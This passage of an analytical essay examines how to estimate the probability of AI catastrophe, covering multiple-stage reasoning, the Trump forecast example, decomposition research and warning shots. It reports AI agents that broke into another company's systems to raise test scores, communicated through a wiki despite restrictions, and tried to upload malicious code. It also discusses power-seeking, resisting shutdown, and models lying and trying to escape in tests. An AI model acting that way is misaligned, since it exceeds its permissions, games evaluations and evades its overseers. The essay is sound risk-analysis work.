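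Sceptics would answer that if one of the things needed for survival goes wrong, disaster does not necessarily follow, because people would notice the problem and fix it. Counting steps cannot settle this disagreement, which is about what happens by default when advanced AI arrives and something goes wrong. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares agrees that the risk is at least 5% but thinks it is far higher, partly because he regards survival as the outcome that needs everything to go right.

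Tversky and Kahneman's research doesn't clearly favour the sceptics here either. They warned that thinking in scenarios makes people favour an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, over an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. A company's plan for keeping its AI safe is a series of likely steps, so people who imagine it working may overrate its chance of success for the same reason that others overrate a detailed story of catastrophe.

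Readers of the institute's summary also argued about the burden of proof. One thought the worried side needed long arguments because it was predicting a break with history, while a sceptic only had to point out that nothing like this had ever happened. Another accepted that explanation but didn't think it helped the worried side's case, since long and complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. That is a fair reason for a low prior, but it is less useful for deciding how much to raise the probability once parts of the argument have come true, because fewer parts are left that could be wrong.

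### Thorstad's improbable stage

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the power-seeking stage. In his blog series *Exaggerating the Risks*, he criticised Carlsmith's report for moving too quickly from the claim that power would be *useful* to AI systems to the claim that they would try to take it from humanity. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the objection in full.

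Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, and power is the standard example. Thorstad accepts that power would help with many goals, but he doesn't think it follows that most intelligent agents would pursue it, let alone far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He calls the stronger claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and argues that Carlsmith's scenario requires it. For example, Thorstad finds money useful and hopes for a monthly salary, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

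Researchers have recorded many small cases of AI systems pursuing the wrong thing. One system, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, then started collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad accepts these cases but thinks they prove little, since even a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have faulty goals. He argues that none of them comes close to the degree of misdirection the scenario needs, and that many involve very simple systems. When he asked GPT-4o, a far more capable model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

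He also examines a 2021 attempt by Alexander Turner and colleagues to prove the point mathematically. They modelled an agent that moves between states, each with a reward. They proved that moves that keep more options open are best under at least as many arrangements of the same rewards across the states as moves that close options off. A shut-down agent has no options left, so agents would tend to resist being switched off.

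Thorstad replies that the number of possible arrangements is little evidence of which one training will produce. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list would create many more criminal arrangements, but the fact that these arrangements are possible doesn't make him more likely to become a criminal. He also imagines replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. The theorem would then imply that most agents tend to go to Dreamland and stay there. If a clever agent wouldn't go there just because it contains many states, then counting states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

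These are strong objections to the theorem as an argument for catastrophe. The exchange with GPT-4o is much weaker evidence, because it shows only what a model says it would do. In July 2026, a month after Thorstad's paper, OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers to improve their test scores. The models were advanced general systems, and by Thorstad's own comparison their behaviour was closer to robbing a bank than to hoping for a salary. The incident weakens his point that the known cases are minor and mostly involve simple systems. But it was still very far from an attempt to disempower humanity, which is the stage he doubts.

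Thorstad's argument also doesn't justify a number as low as his one in five million. Showing that the leading arguments for a claim fail is a reason not to rely on them, but it doesn't make the claim nearly impossible. If Carlsmith's other probabilities were all right, the premise about power-seeking would need a probability of about one in 400,000 to produce that total. Thorstad can put some of his doubt elsewhere, since he has also challenged the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself far beyond human level. But a lower total requires him to be more confident that some stage won't happen, so unexpected evidence for that stage should raise his estimate more.

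### Whether anyone can know the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, but they argue that nothing in the past is similar enough to human extinction by AI. The second is to derive the probability from a reliable theory, which they say doesn't exist. The third is personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

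They contrast AI with asteroids. Because astronomers understand how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, they can use the thousands of small impacts they have observed to estimate the frequency of large ones that nobody has seen. No one has established a comparable relationship between chatbot misbehaviour and human extinction.

A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one forecaster always reports the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would report a one-in-a-million risk as 1%, which is ten thousand times too high. But the two differ only on rare events, and even there the error has little effect on the score under standard scoring formulas. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster ahead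 under the logarithmic formula, and about a trillion under the Brier score, another common formula. Going too low is far riskier for a forecaster, because the logarithmic formula gives an infinite penalty for saying 0% about something that then happens.

They also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They don't examine reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI development.

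One reader replied that the uncertainty applies in both directions. The essay says that such restrictions would probably *increase* existential risk, which is hard to know if nobody can estimate that risk. Likewise, in the five-stage example, if nobody can justify Carlsmith's 40%, nobody can justify a sceptic's 5% and 10% either. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a reason to distrust every total, including the low ones, and they prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) takes a similar view of the evidence and offers policymakers ways to describe their uncertainty without probabilities.

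The limit on how much a sign can raise the risk still holds under this criticism, because it depends only on the probability of the sign. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can usefully forecast nearer events, such as AI milestones. Someone who refuses to put a number on catastrophe can still say that a sign they thought 96% likely should raise the risk by no more than about 4% of its earlier value, whatever that was.

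Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that a milestone can be much narrower than its name. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number. But the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they think is weak evidence even about whether AI will replace workers. An AI that passes the exams would meet the question's definition without confirming the stage that people care about.

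### After the incidents of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society while remaining tools. It contrasts this view with treating AI as a separate species that may become superintelligent. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), told readers who had moved towards the thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them that they might have misunderstood it. This was principled, since the evidence seemed to help their side. But if a disappointing model doesn't support the thesis, an impressive one shouldn't do much to refute it, and critics can reasonably ask what evidence would refute it.

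The break-ins of 2026 came closer to a test. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They treated the Hugging Face incident as one of several, along with OpenAI agents that used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and agents that attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code. According to them, AI safety researchers mostly saw a crisis in making AI systems pursue the right goals, one that would get worse as the systems learned to reason covertly. They presented their own position as a middle ground between those researchers and the cybersecurity community.

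Other writers objected to the word "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and hides important issues, though its own headline also reports that increasingly worried researchers want AI development to slow down. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, with Nobel Suhendra, 2026) also rejects the word but adds that the systems still pose risks.

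The word people use for the break-in affects the probability they assign, because it determines which stage they think they have seen. If the OpenAI agents were capable tools pursuing a high test score in a badly sealed environment, the break-in confirms an early stage that many sceptics already expected. If the agents were seeking power or access that nobody had given them, the break-in is a small version of the stage Thorstad considers improbable.

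## The view that multiplying stages understates the risk

The sceptic with five stages got 0.36% by giving each stage a probability and multiplying. Many people who worry about AI distrust low estimates made this way. Yudkowsky, who named the method the multiple-stage fallacy, objects that multiplying moderate probabilities for each stage an event must pass through can make almost anything look improbable, including things that go on to happen. He used to call it the Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy, because people defend the low result by warning against the conjunction fallacy.

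### Nate Silver's six stages

Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by Nate Silver, a statistician famous for his election forecasts. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on an online reference site, lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to survive: "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each stage, and multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%.

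By late March 2016 Trump had survived the first four stages. On Silver's figures, he had a 50% chance of surviving each of the remaining two, and so a 25% chance of winning the nomination. Prediction markets, where people bet on such questions, put his chance at about 75%, and he went on to win it.

Trump's win doesn't show that 2% was wrong, since things with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Arbital accepts that a low figure may have been reasonable in August. The March figures are more damaging, because Silver's stages implied that Trump would still be a 3 to 1 outsider after winning four rounds, while the markets had him as a 3 to 1 favourite.

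Silver gave the first four stages a combined probability of 1 in 16, so under the rule for a confirmed stage, passing them should multiply the total by 16, from 1.6% to 25%. To reach 75% with the same multiplier, he would have had to start at 4.7%. If he was right about the first four stages and the markets were right about the last two, his original total was a third of what it should have been, though even at 4.7% Trump was a long shot.

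Even this comparison is a little unfair to Silver. By March, market prices reflected how easily Trump had won and which rivals were left, not just that he had survived, so part of the gap between 25% and 75% may be due to news that nobody could have had in August.

*The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) reports that Silver also blamed the lack of a statistical model. He called his early percentages "subjective odds" and said he had no model partly because the modern nomination process only goes back to 1972. Morris also reports that Silver was giving Trump 12 or 13% in early January. Iowa hadn't voted yet, so Trump had passed two stages at most, and four remaining coin tosses would have put him at about 6%. Silver had apparently raised his estimate above what his own stages implied.

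In Business Insider's *NATE SILVER: Why I 'screwed up' on Donald Trump*, Silver looked back on his early forecasts about Trump and thought they were overconfident, though he pointed out that a single event is a poor test of a probability. Before the 2012 election, he had criticised experts for being too sure that another outsider, Herman Cain, would fail. Cain dropped out a month later, and Silver said he "over-learned" the lesson.

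Silver also suggested that a better starting figure would have been 10 to 12%. He had found six or eight comparable candidates in earlier races, all of whom lost. Someone who starts with no idea how often such candidates win should give the next one a 1 in 8 chance after seeing six out of six lose, or a 1 in 10 chance after eight out of eight. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, doubted that Silver would have published this revision if Trump had lost. Wang, who forecast the same race from the polls, thought the new figure was high enough to reduce the embarrassment and low enough to stay credible.

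### Three ways the product comes out too low

Yudkowsky mainly blames a failure to condition each stage on the earlier ones. The probability of the fifth stage should be its probability in a world where the first four have happened. He suspects that Silver pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring. A Trump who had beaten the field by March must have had strengths that Silver hadn't noticed, and those strengths would also help him collect delegates.

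People who know the rule can still fail to apply it, because an imagined surprise changes their minds less than a real one. Carlsmith raised his own 5% estimate for much the same reason.

People are also reluctant to assign high probabilities. For the markets to be right in March, Trump needed something like a 90% chance of getting enough delegates and then an 80% chance of winning at the convention. Yudkowsky points out that those numbers would have sounded overconfident without a market to back them up, especially to readers who know that people are often wrong when they say they are 90% sure. But someone who refuses to go above 80% for any stage will give a ten-stage event at most an 11% chance, even if it is nearly certain. Being cautious about each stage thus makes them very confident that the event won't happen, and a sceptic can lower the estimate further by adding more stages.

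The last error is to treat a stage as necessary when events can skip it. Trump won so many delegates that there was no fight at the convention, so he never had to survive Silver's sixth stage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes out the general rule for its own subject. If E is an existential outcome and C is a particular AI catastrophe that might lead to it, then:

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

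Multiplying the probabilities of the stages gives the probability of only one route to the outcome. The total risk also includes every other route to the same outcome, such as people losing control so gradually that no catastrophe ever takes place. Leaving those routes out amounts to assuming that their probability is zero.

A very small product can also understate the risk because the argument behind it may be flawed. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) illustrates this with a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion, which is the chance if the report's argument is sound. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, the total is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

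The same thing happens on a smaller scale to the sceptic's estimate of 0.36%. If there is a 10% chance that the list of stages is badly wrong, and the risk would then be 5%, the total rises to 0.82%. This kind of correction could raise or lower a total near 50%, but it can lower a total close to zero only very slightly.

### Two kinds of world

A small example shows how much damage the failure to condition can do by itself. Suppose that the world is equally likely to be fragile or sturdy, and nobody can tell which. A catastrophe needs four stages. In a fragile world each stage has an 80% chance of happening, and in a sturdy world each has a 20% chance. The probability of all four is:

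0.5 × 0.8⁴ + 0.5 × 0.2⁴ = 20.6%

Each stage has a 50% chance when averaged over the two kinds of world. Multiplying the four averages gives 6.25%, less than a third of the right answer.

This person overlooks that the first stage is evidence about the world. If it happens, the probability that the world is fragile rises from 50% to 80%, which makes the second stage 68% likely. If each earlier stage has happened, the third is 76% likely and the fourth 79%. Multiplying 50%, 68%, 76% and 79% gives the correct 20.6%, apart from rounding, so multiplying the stages does not in itself understate the risk.

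| Stages seen so far | Correct probability of catastrophe | Probability from multiplying averages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 6.25% |
| One | 41% | 12.5% |
| Two | 60% | 25% |
| Three | 79% | 50% |
| Four | 100% | 100% |

Confirming the first stage doubles both people's estimates, because both gave it a 50% chance and the size of the increase depends only on that chance. The fallacy doesn't change this rule, but it makes the starting estimate too low, along with the estimated chance of the remaining stages. After the first stage, the person who multiplied averages thinks there is a 12.5% chance that the other three will follow, when the real chance is 41%.

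The proportional changes also differ at later stages. The person who multiplied averages is equally surprised by each stage, so they double their estimate every time. The person who calculated correctly finds later stages less surprising, so the second raises their estimate by a factor of only 1.5 and the third by 1.3. People who commit the fallacy therefore make larger proportional changes than they should, but their estimates are still too low until the last stage.

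Suppose someone starts at 6.25%, sees the first stage, and only then realises that the stages are connected. Their estimate jumps to 41%, more than a sixfold rise. Under the 1 in x rule, they should have given their estimate at most a 15% chance of ever rising that far, yet they had given the first stage a 50% chance. Seeing that stage justified only a doubling. The rest of the jump corrects a mistake they could have found earlier, so someone who had noticed the connection from the start shouldn't raise their estimate by as large a factor.

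One stage can also make a later stage less likely. If two stages each have a 50% chance overall, but the second has only a 20% chance once the first has happened, the chance of both is 10%, whereas multiplying the overall chances gives 25%. An early AI accident would have this effect if it frightened governments into acting, and multiplying the overall chances would then overstate the risk.

The size of the bias should therefore depend on what connects the stages. It should be small when they have unrelated causes, and large when one hidden fact makes all of them likely. It should also be large when the estimate is part of a disagreement. A sceptic usually works through a catastrophe scenario because somebody else believes it. Each stage that comes true is some evidence that the other person understands the world better, so the sceptic should trust that person more about the remaining stages,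 even without understanding what they got right. This adjustment is hard to make in advance, because the sceptic has to imagine being wrong without knowing why.

### Carlsmith's stages and Soares's

Carlsmith saw the criticism coming. His report cites Yudkowsky and warns that if people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, adding premises will drive the total down. It also warns that using very few premises can hide how many things have to happen. As a check, he rewrote his six premises as three. Soares then filled in his own numbers for the three in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

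| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and financially feasible | 65% | 85% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 35% | 95% |
| Deployed systems disempower humans on the scale of an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| All three | about 5% | about 77% |

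Soares suspects that Carlsmith's 5% is a product of the number of stages. If people try to sound reasonably uncertain about every stage, they will tend to put each probability near a half, and *n* stages will give about 1 in 2ⁿ. Six stages then give 1.6% and three give 12.5%, whatever the subject, and Soares notes that 5% falls between these figures.

Carlsmith got about 5% whether he used three premises or six, which is weak evidence against the view that multiplying stages understates the risk. It is weak because he had grown used to the six premises and was trying to keep his answers consistent. A fairer test would need people who had never seen the six-premise version.

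Soares tried the experiment on himself, giving quick probabilities for all six premises (85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%). Their product was about 69%, 8 percentage points below his result for three. He took this as a sign that he too had failed to correct fully for the fallacy.

Eight points is small compared with the gap between 5% and 77%. Soares's total is about 17 times Carlsmith's, and the first premise accounts for a factor of 1.3, the second for 2.7 and the third for almost 5. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether people can build AI systems that don't seek power, and whether they could stop the ones that do. Soares says that a gap this wide implies substantial disagreement about AI. The fallacy could explain more of the gap only if Carlsmith's estimates for the second and third premises, 35% and 20%, were low because he hadn't properly imagined the earlier premises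 coming true.

Soares thinks something like this did happen. He argues that the future usually surprises people, so if the first one or two stages that somebody predicted do happen, that person probably had some real insight, and the later stages should look much more likely. Carlsmith agrees with the principle and suggests some facts that might connect his premises. AI might improve very suddenly, civilisation might be generally incompetent, or Yudkowsky might be right about most things. But he sees no obvious reason why the difficulty of controlling AI should depend on when it arrives or how well people respond. The best connection he can find is the last one, about whose judgement to trust.

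On that view, an event like the Hugging Face break-in could also show that the people who expected it understand AI better than their critics do, but only if the critics expected something different.

Carlsmith also defends splitting arguments up. He thinks every argument has a true number of parts, and that a good breakdown finds it. If someone predicts that a person will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, the right response is to estimate the probability of each part and multiply. When a single fact connects several stages, he would make that fact a premise. In the Trump case, he would ask how likely it was that Trump was a very effective campaigner, then estimate his chances in each case. The example above uses the same method when it separates two kinds of world. For AI, he regards three premises as close to the minimum, since AI has to arrive,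 controlling it has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve that problem.

Soares doesn't think shortening the list of stages is enough. He also wants people to multiply the probabilities of the things survival requires, and to reconcile the two results. In his illustration, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), the technical problem is fairly easy (75%), and researchers take the danger seriously and handle it competently (60%). This gives a 22.5% chance of survival. He says these aren't his real numbers and are only meant to show what such an argument feels like.

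Carlsmith replied that people would surely have some chance of surviving without all three requirements. This applies Yudkowsky's own objection about skipped stages to a pessimistic argument. If humanity is sure to survive when all three requirements are met and has a 30% chance otherwise, the total chance of survival rises from 22.5% to about 46%. A chain of requirements can therefore understate the chance of survival as easily as the chance of catastrophe.

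### In defence of multiplying

Yudkowsky's post also attacked a calculation by the blogger Jeff Kaufman as an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics would work for him, meaning that someone would freeze him after death and a later civilisation would revive him. He listed everything that had to go right, multiplied the probabilities, and got a low number. Kaufman (2016) answers the charges one by one in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*.

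He says he had conditioned each estimate on the earlier steps and explained this in a footnote. For instance, his figure for the cryonics company going out of business was the chance that it would fail given that society hadn't collapsed. He gave a low probability to the simulation being too expensive to run, because a civilisation that could scan and simulate a frozen brain would probably have very cheap computing. He put the chance of physical revival, an alternative to simulation, at under 0.1% because the chemicals that protect the tissue are so toxic. He also says he wasn't looking for a reason to say no, since he had set a threshold beforehand and would have signed up if the total had passed it.

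Kaufman concedes that nobody can fully absorb a surprise that hasn't happened, and calls this a reason to take such predictions less seriously. A reader of Yudkowsky's post showed how the problem might affect Kaufman's numbers. By the reader's count, Kaufman had given about a 3% chance that everything would go well through years of safe storage. If it did, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would make nine of the ten later things that could go wrong less likely. The reader doubted that anyone could make this adjustment properly across some 30 estimates.

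Whatever Kaufman's numbers are worth, the formula he used is exact. For any four events:

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem, and it doesn't require the events to be independent. The errors Yudkowsky describes all concern the numbers people put into it or the claim that all the stages are needed. Calling the method itself a fallacy lets critics dismiss an estimate by counting its stages, without saying which probability is too low. Several readers of Yudkowsky's post complained about this, and one thought that trusting flimsy models too much is a bigger problem than being too modest about each stage.

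Multiplying stages doesn't always give a small total. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) multiplies the probabilities of seven events needed for AI to transform the economy, then considers the objection that this framework is a trick because accepting a long chain nearly guarantees a small total. In response, the paper applies the same seven events to the year 2100 and gets about 41%. That takes an average of 88% per event, compared with less than 52% for 2043, so its authors were evidently willing to use high probabilities when they believed them. The check doesn't show whether they conditioned correctly for 2043, which is where a hidden connection between the events would distort the estimate most.

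Kaufman thinks multiplying stages is generally a good method. Businesses use it to predict what share of people will buy something, by estimating the share who will complete each step toward the purchase. He says this works much better than guessing the final share directly. But a business can count how many customers completed each step last month, and forecasters of catastrophe have no such counts. More relevant support comes from a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that its best forecasters multiplied stages all the time and that he had never heard anyone call the method inaccurate.

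### The opposite error with many routes

People who stress how many ways there are to reach disaster can make the same mistakes in reverse. Soares himself notes that if an event can happen in any of *n* ways, and someone gives each a 50% chance given that the earlier ones failed, the total probability is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, or 98% for six ways. He raised this because Carlsmith's positive version of the argument lists several ways to avoid catastrophe, which makes survival look likely for the same reason that a long chain of stages makes catastrophe look unlikely.

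Pessimists can make the same error just as easily. Suppose someone thinks of ten independent ways in which AI could destroy civilisation and gives each a 5% chance, because anything lower would sound complacent. The chance that at least one happens is then about 40%. If the right figure is 0.5% each, the chance is about 5%. Few people can intuitively distinguish 5% from 0.5% for an event that has never happened, and adding more routes makes the error larger.

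Hidden connections between events also matter when any one event is enough for disaster. In the example of the fragile and sturdy worlds, the true risk would then be 79%, but treating the four events as independent, with a 50% chance each, gives 94%. Similarly, if several routes to an AI catastrophe all depend on AI systems seeking power, they will tend to be open or closed together, and treating them as independent overstates the total risk.

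This version is harder to catch because people seldom write it down. A sceptic who multiplies six numbers in print lets readers criticise each one, whereas someone who argues that doom could come about in any of several ways often gives no numbers.

### Whether splitting a question improves forecasts

Psychologists have tested whether people estimate better when they break a problem into parts, a technique called decomposition. *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, 1975) describes an early experiment in which 151 people received either a whole problem or the same problem in pieces. Those who received the pieces gave better answers, especially on subjects they knew little about. A later review, *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (2016), lists 17 comparisons. In the nine that measured how much decomposition reduced error, the average reduction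 was 35%.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, asked 280 people to estimate ten quantities, either directly or by estimating parts and multiplying them. Multiplying parts helped a great deal with large, unfamiliar numbers but often made estimates of smaller numbers worse. It reduced the typical error from a factor of 93 to a factor of 1.9 for the number of car accidents in the United States each year, but increased it from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47 for the number of Argentines who moved there each year.

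MacGregor and Armstrong concluded that the parts must be easier to estimate than the whole, and that their errors should not all be in the same direction. Two parts that are each 20% too high make the product 44% too high. The error grows with the number of parts. If someone sets the probabilities of all six of Carlsmith's premises 20% too low, the product is about a quarter of its correct value.

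It isn't clear that the stages of an AI catastrophe meet either condition. Carlsmith found his third premise especially hard to judge, and a person's general optimism or pessimism could easily push all six estimates the same way. The experiments also dealt with quantities such as bushels of wheat, so they didn't test how well people can estimate one stage while assuming the earlier ones have happened. The researchers expected people guessing directly to overestimate very small numbers as well as underestimate very large ones, which favours the sceptics, but they tested only the large ones.

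More recent experiments have tested AI models on real forecasting questions. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, gave four models 100 questions with 38 different sets of instructions. Instructions to break the event into parts made the forecasts slightly worse, but the difference could easily be chance. Instructions to use Bayesian reasoning made them clearly worse, adding 0.03 to a Brier score of roughly 0.2, where lower is better. The models were from 2024 and could not look anything up.

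Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had more success with a newer model that could draw on web research. For each of 500 questions, an AI agent wrote three to five smaller, related questions, which a model researched and forecast first. The Brier score of the final forecasts improved from 0.141 to 0.132. But the model received the smaller forecasts as input and didn't have to multiply them. It also received the research behind them, some of it gathered two days later, so the improvement may have come from the extra information.

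That procedure avoids the worst of Yudkowsky's errors because forecasters don't have to use the product of the stage probabilities as their total. They can allow for connections between stages and for routes to catastrophe that the stages leave out. People can do something similar by estimating the probability of a catastrophe both directly and in stages. If the two answers are far apart, at least one is wrong, and people can argue about the probability of each stage.

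## The view that a warning sign can lower the risk

The views so far treat an early sign as information about how dangerous the world already was. An early sign of an earthquake can't be more than that, because people can't stop the fault from slipping. But an AI catastrophe depends partly on what companies and governments do, and a frightening event may change what they do. People who work on AI risk use the term "warning shot" for an event that causes harm or alarm, but not catastrophe, and that might lead people to act. Some of them think the right warning shot would make the world safer than it was before.

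### What a sign reveals and what it causes

News of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face should raise the estimate, because such a break-in is more likely if AI systems are hard to control. The news may also lead people to take precautions, which should lower the estimate. The increase can still be larger than the decrease. For example, a patient whose scan finds a tumour has more reason to fear dying of cancer than before the scan, even though finding the tumour makes treatment possible.

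Either effect can be larger, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 25% chance that advanced AI is hard to control. If it is, and nobody takes extra precautions, the chance of disaster is 40%. If it is easy to control, there is no danger. A frightening incident happens in 60% of the hard cases and 20% of the easy ones, so its overall probability is 30%. After an incident, the chance that AI is hard to control rises to 50%, and the risk of disaster without any response would be 20%. The table shows the estimates if people respond.

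| | Response removes a quarter of the danger | Response removes four-fifths of it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate beforehand | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| Estimate after an incident | 15% | 4% |
| Estimate if no incident happens | 5.7% | 5.7% |

The estimate falls with the strong response but nearly doubles with the weak one, even though the weak response cuts the risk from 20% to 15%. In this example, people have to remove more than 71% of the risk for the estimate to fall, because the incident is such strong evidence that AI is hard to control.

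Anyone who expects the strong response should raise their estimate slightly, from 5.2% to 5.7%, if the incident never happens, because nothing will have frightened people into taking precautions.

If every route to the disaster passes through stage A, seeing A can't lower the estimated risk. By the rule for a confirmed stage, the risk after A is P(D) / P(A), which can't be smaller than P(D). This is true however well people respond, because P(D) already allowed for their likely response. A sign can lower the estimate only if the disaster could also have happened without it. In the example, 40% of the hard cases have no incident, and any disaster in those cases comes without warning.

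The response to a warning sign can still be better than expected, and forecasters should lower their estimate when they learn that it was. This news is separate from the warning sign itself, but forecasters can easily confuse the two.

### Danger that people can see and answer

The hopeful version of this view assumes that AI will become dangerous gradually, so that systems will misbehave while they are still weak enough to switch off, and engineers will study and fix the faults before the next systems arrive. Several sceptics in the 2023 project run by Rosenberg and colleagues made similar arguments. One compared humanity to an immune system that reacts when something harmful appears. An AI doing something bad would therefore not be enough to raise this person's forecast.

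The same sceptic described a "warning paradox". Their own forecast was low partly because safety researchers' forecasts were high, since worried researchers would work on the problem. The researchers' forecasts might be high partly because people like the sceptic weren't worried. Both sides could be reasoning correctly, but the sceptic's low forecast depends on other people continuing to worry.

The gradual growth of a danger helps only if people respond faster than the danger grows. Participants on the concerned side replied that governments had responded poorly to nuclear weapons and climate change, although many people feared both. They also said that regulation usually comes years after the first problems, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to give AI systems more freedom in the meantime.

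### Three forecasters who became less worried

The project ran in April and May 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, when politicians and the public were beginning to pay attention to AI risk. Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and none raised them. Three of the six cited policy responses as the reason.

One of the three lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly because public opinion had shifted and many leading figures had signed a statement about the danger. Another went from 25% to 20% because important people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which their original estimate had left out.

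This is weak evidence for the view that alarm can reduce risk. The third participant was mostly correcting an omission, and the other two were reacting to attention and statements well before anyone could tell whether these would make AI safer. Rosenberg and colleagues also noticed an inconsistency: concerned participants often said that particular policies would hardly change their estimates, yet a few changed them substantially when policymakers became interested.

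### Ten minutes and an hour

The project also asked participants directly about warning shots. One question was how likely an existential catastrophe would be if two disasters happened. In the first, by 2030, an AI system would kill at least 10,000 people or do at least $1 billion of damage within three days. The second would follow within three years and cause at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage. Participants first spent about ten minutes on their estimates, and later an hour or more.

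In the quick forecasts, made in ten minutes, the concerned group's median was 37% if these "escalating warning shots" happened. In the longer forecasts, made in an hour, it was 17%. The median if they didn't happen was about 23% both times, though the researchers calculated that figure from the participants' other answers rather than asking for it. The group therefore treated the warning shots as a sign of higher risk in the quick forecasts and lower risk in the longer ones.

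One explanation is that people think first of what the event reveals. An AI that kills 100,000 people sounds like an AI that nobody can control, and working out how governments would respond takes longer. The researchers later said the lower figure came mostly from the expected reaction.

But the reversal depends on very few people's answers. In the quick version, six concerned participants would have become more worried and two less. In the longer version, three would have become more worried and four less. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%, and almost none were close to the median. The longer version also added clarifications to the same basic text. For example, it specified that an attack by a terrorist who used AI to build a much deadlier biological weapon would count. Such an attack is weaker evidence about whether AI systems obey people, which may have made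 the event seem less ominous.

The question also implies that whatever people did after the first disaster was not enough to prevent a larger one within three years. Anyone who answered 17% had to believe that the second disaster would prompt a sufficient response even though the first had not.

The sceptics' estimates rose instead. Their median was 0.1% without the disasters, 0.32% with them in the quick version, and 1.3% with them in the longer one. They had relied on AI staying under control and on society responding well to early harm, and the disasters would have shown that they were wrong about both. The concerned group already thought AI was dangerous, so the disasters would change their view of the danger less, and they expected more benefit from other people's alarm. A single incident can therefore bring two groups' estimates closer together by raising one and lowering the other.

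The type of event matters too. In another study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2023 project, experts considered a scenario in which AI systems had taken over some of a country's government powers by 2030, such as by freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year or keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election. The experts thought human extinction was more than twice as likely if something like this happened as if it didn't.

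A reader asked why the researchers were so confident, since such an event might also shock people into action. The researchers replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that people might not react usefully or might find the event especially hard to recover from. That seems plausible, because an AI that controls bank accounts and elections has already removed some of the means people would use to respond.

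### Why a warning may be wasted

Yudkowsky and Soares are much less hopeful. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page published in August 2025 to accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they recall that around 2010 some people thought the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. By 2025 AI models had done both in tests, and the response was a "collective shrug". The models had misbehaved only some of the time and in artificial situations, so each case was easy to dismiss, and after that a slightly more serious attempt was no longer news.

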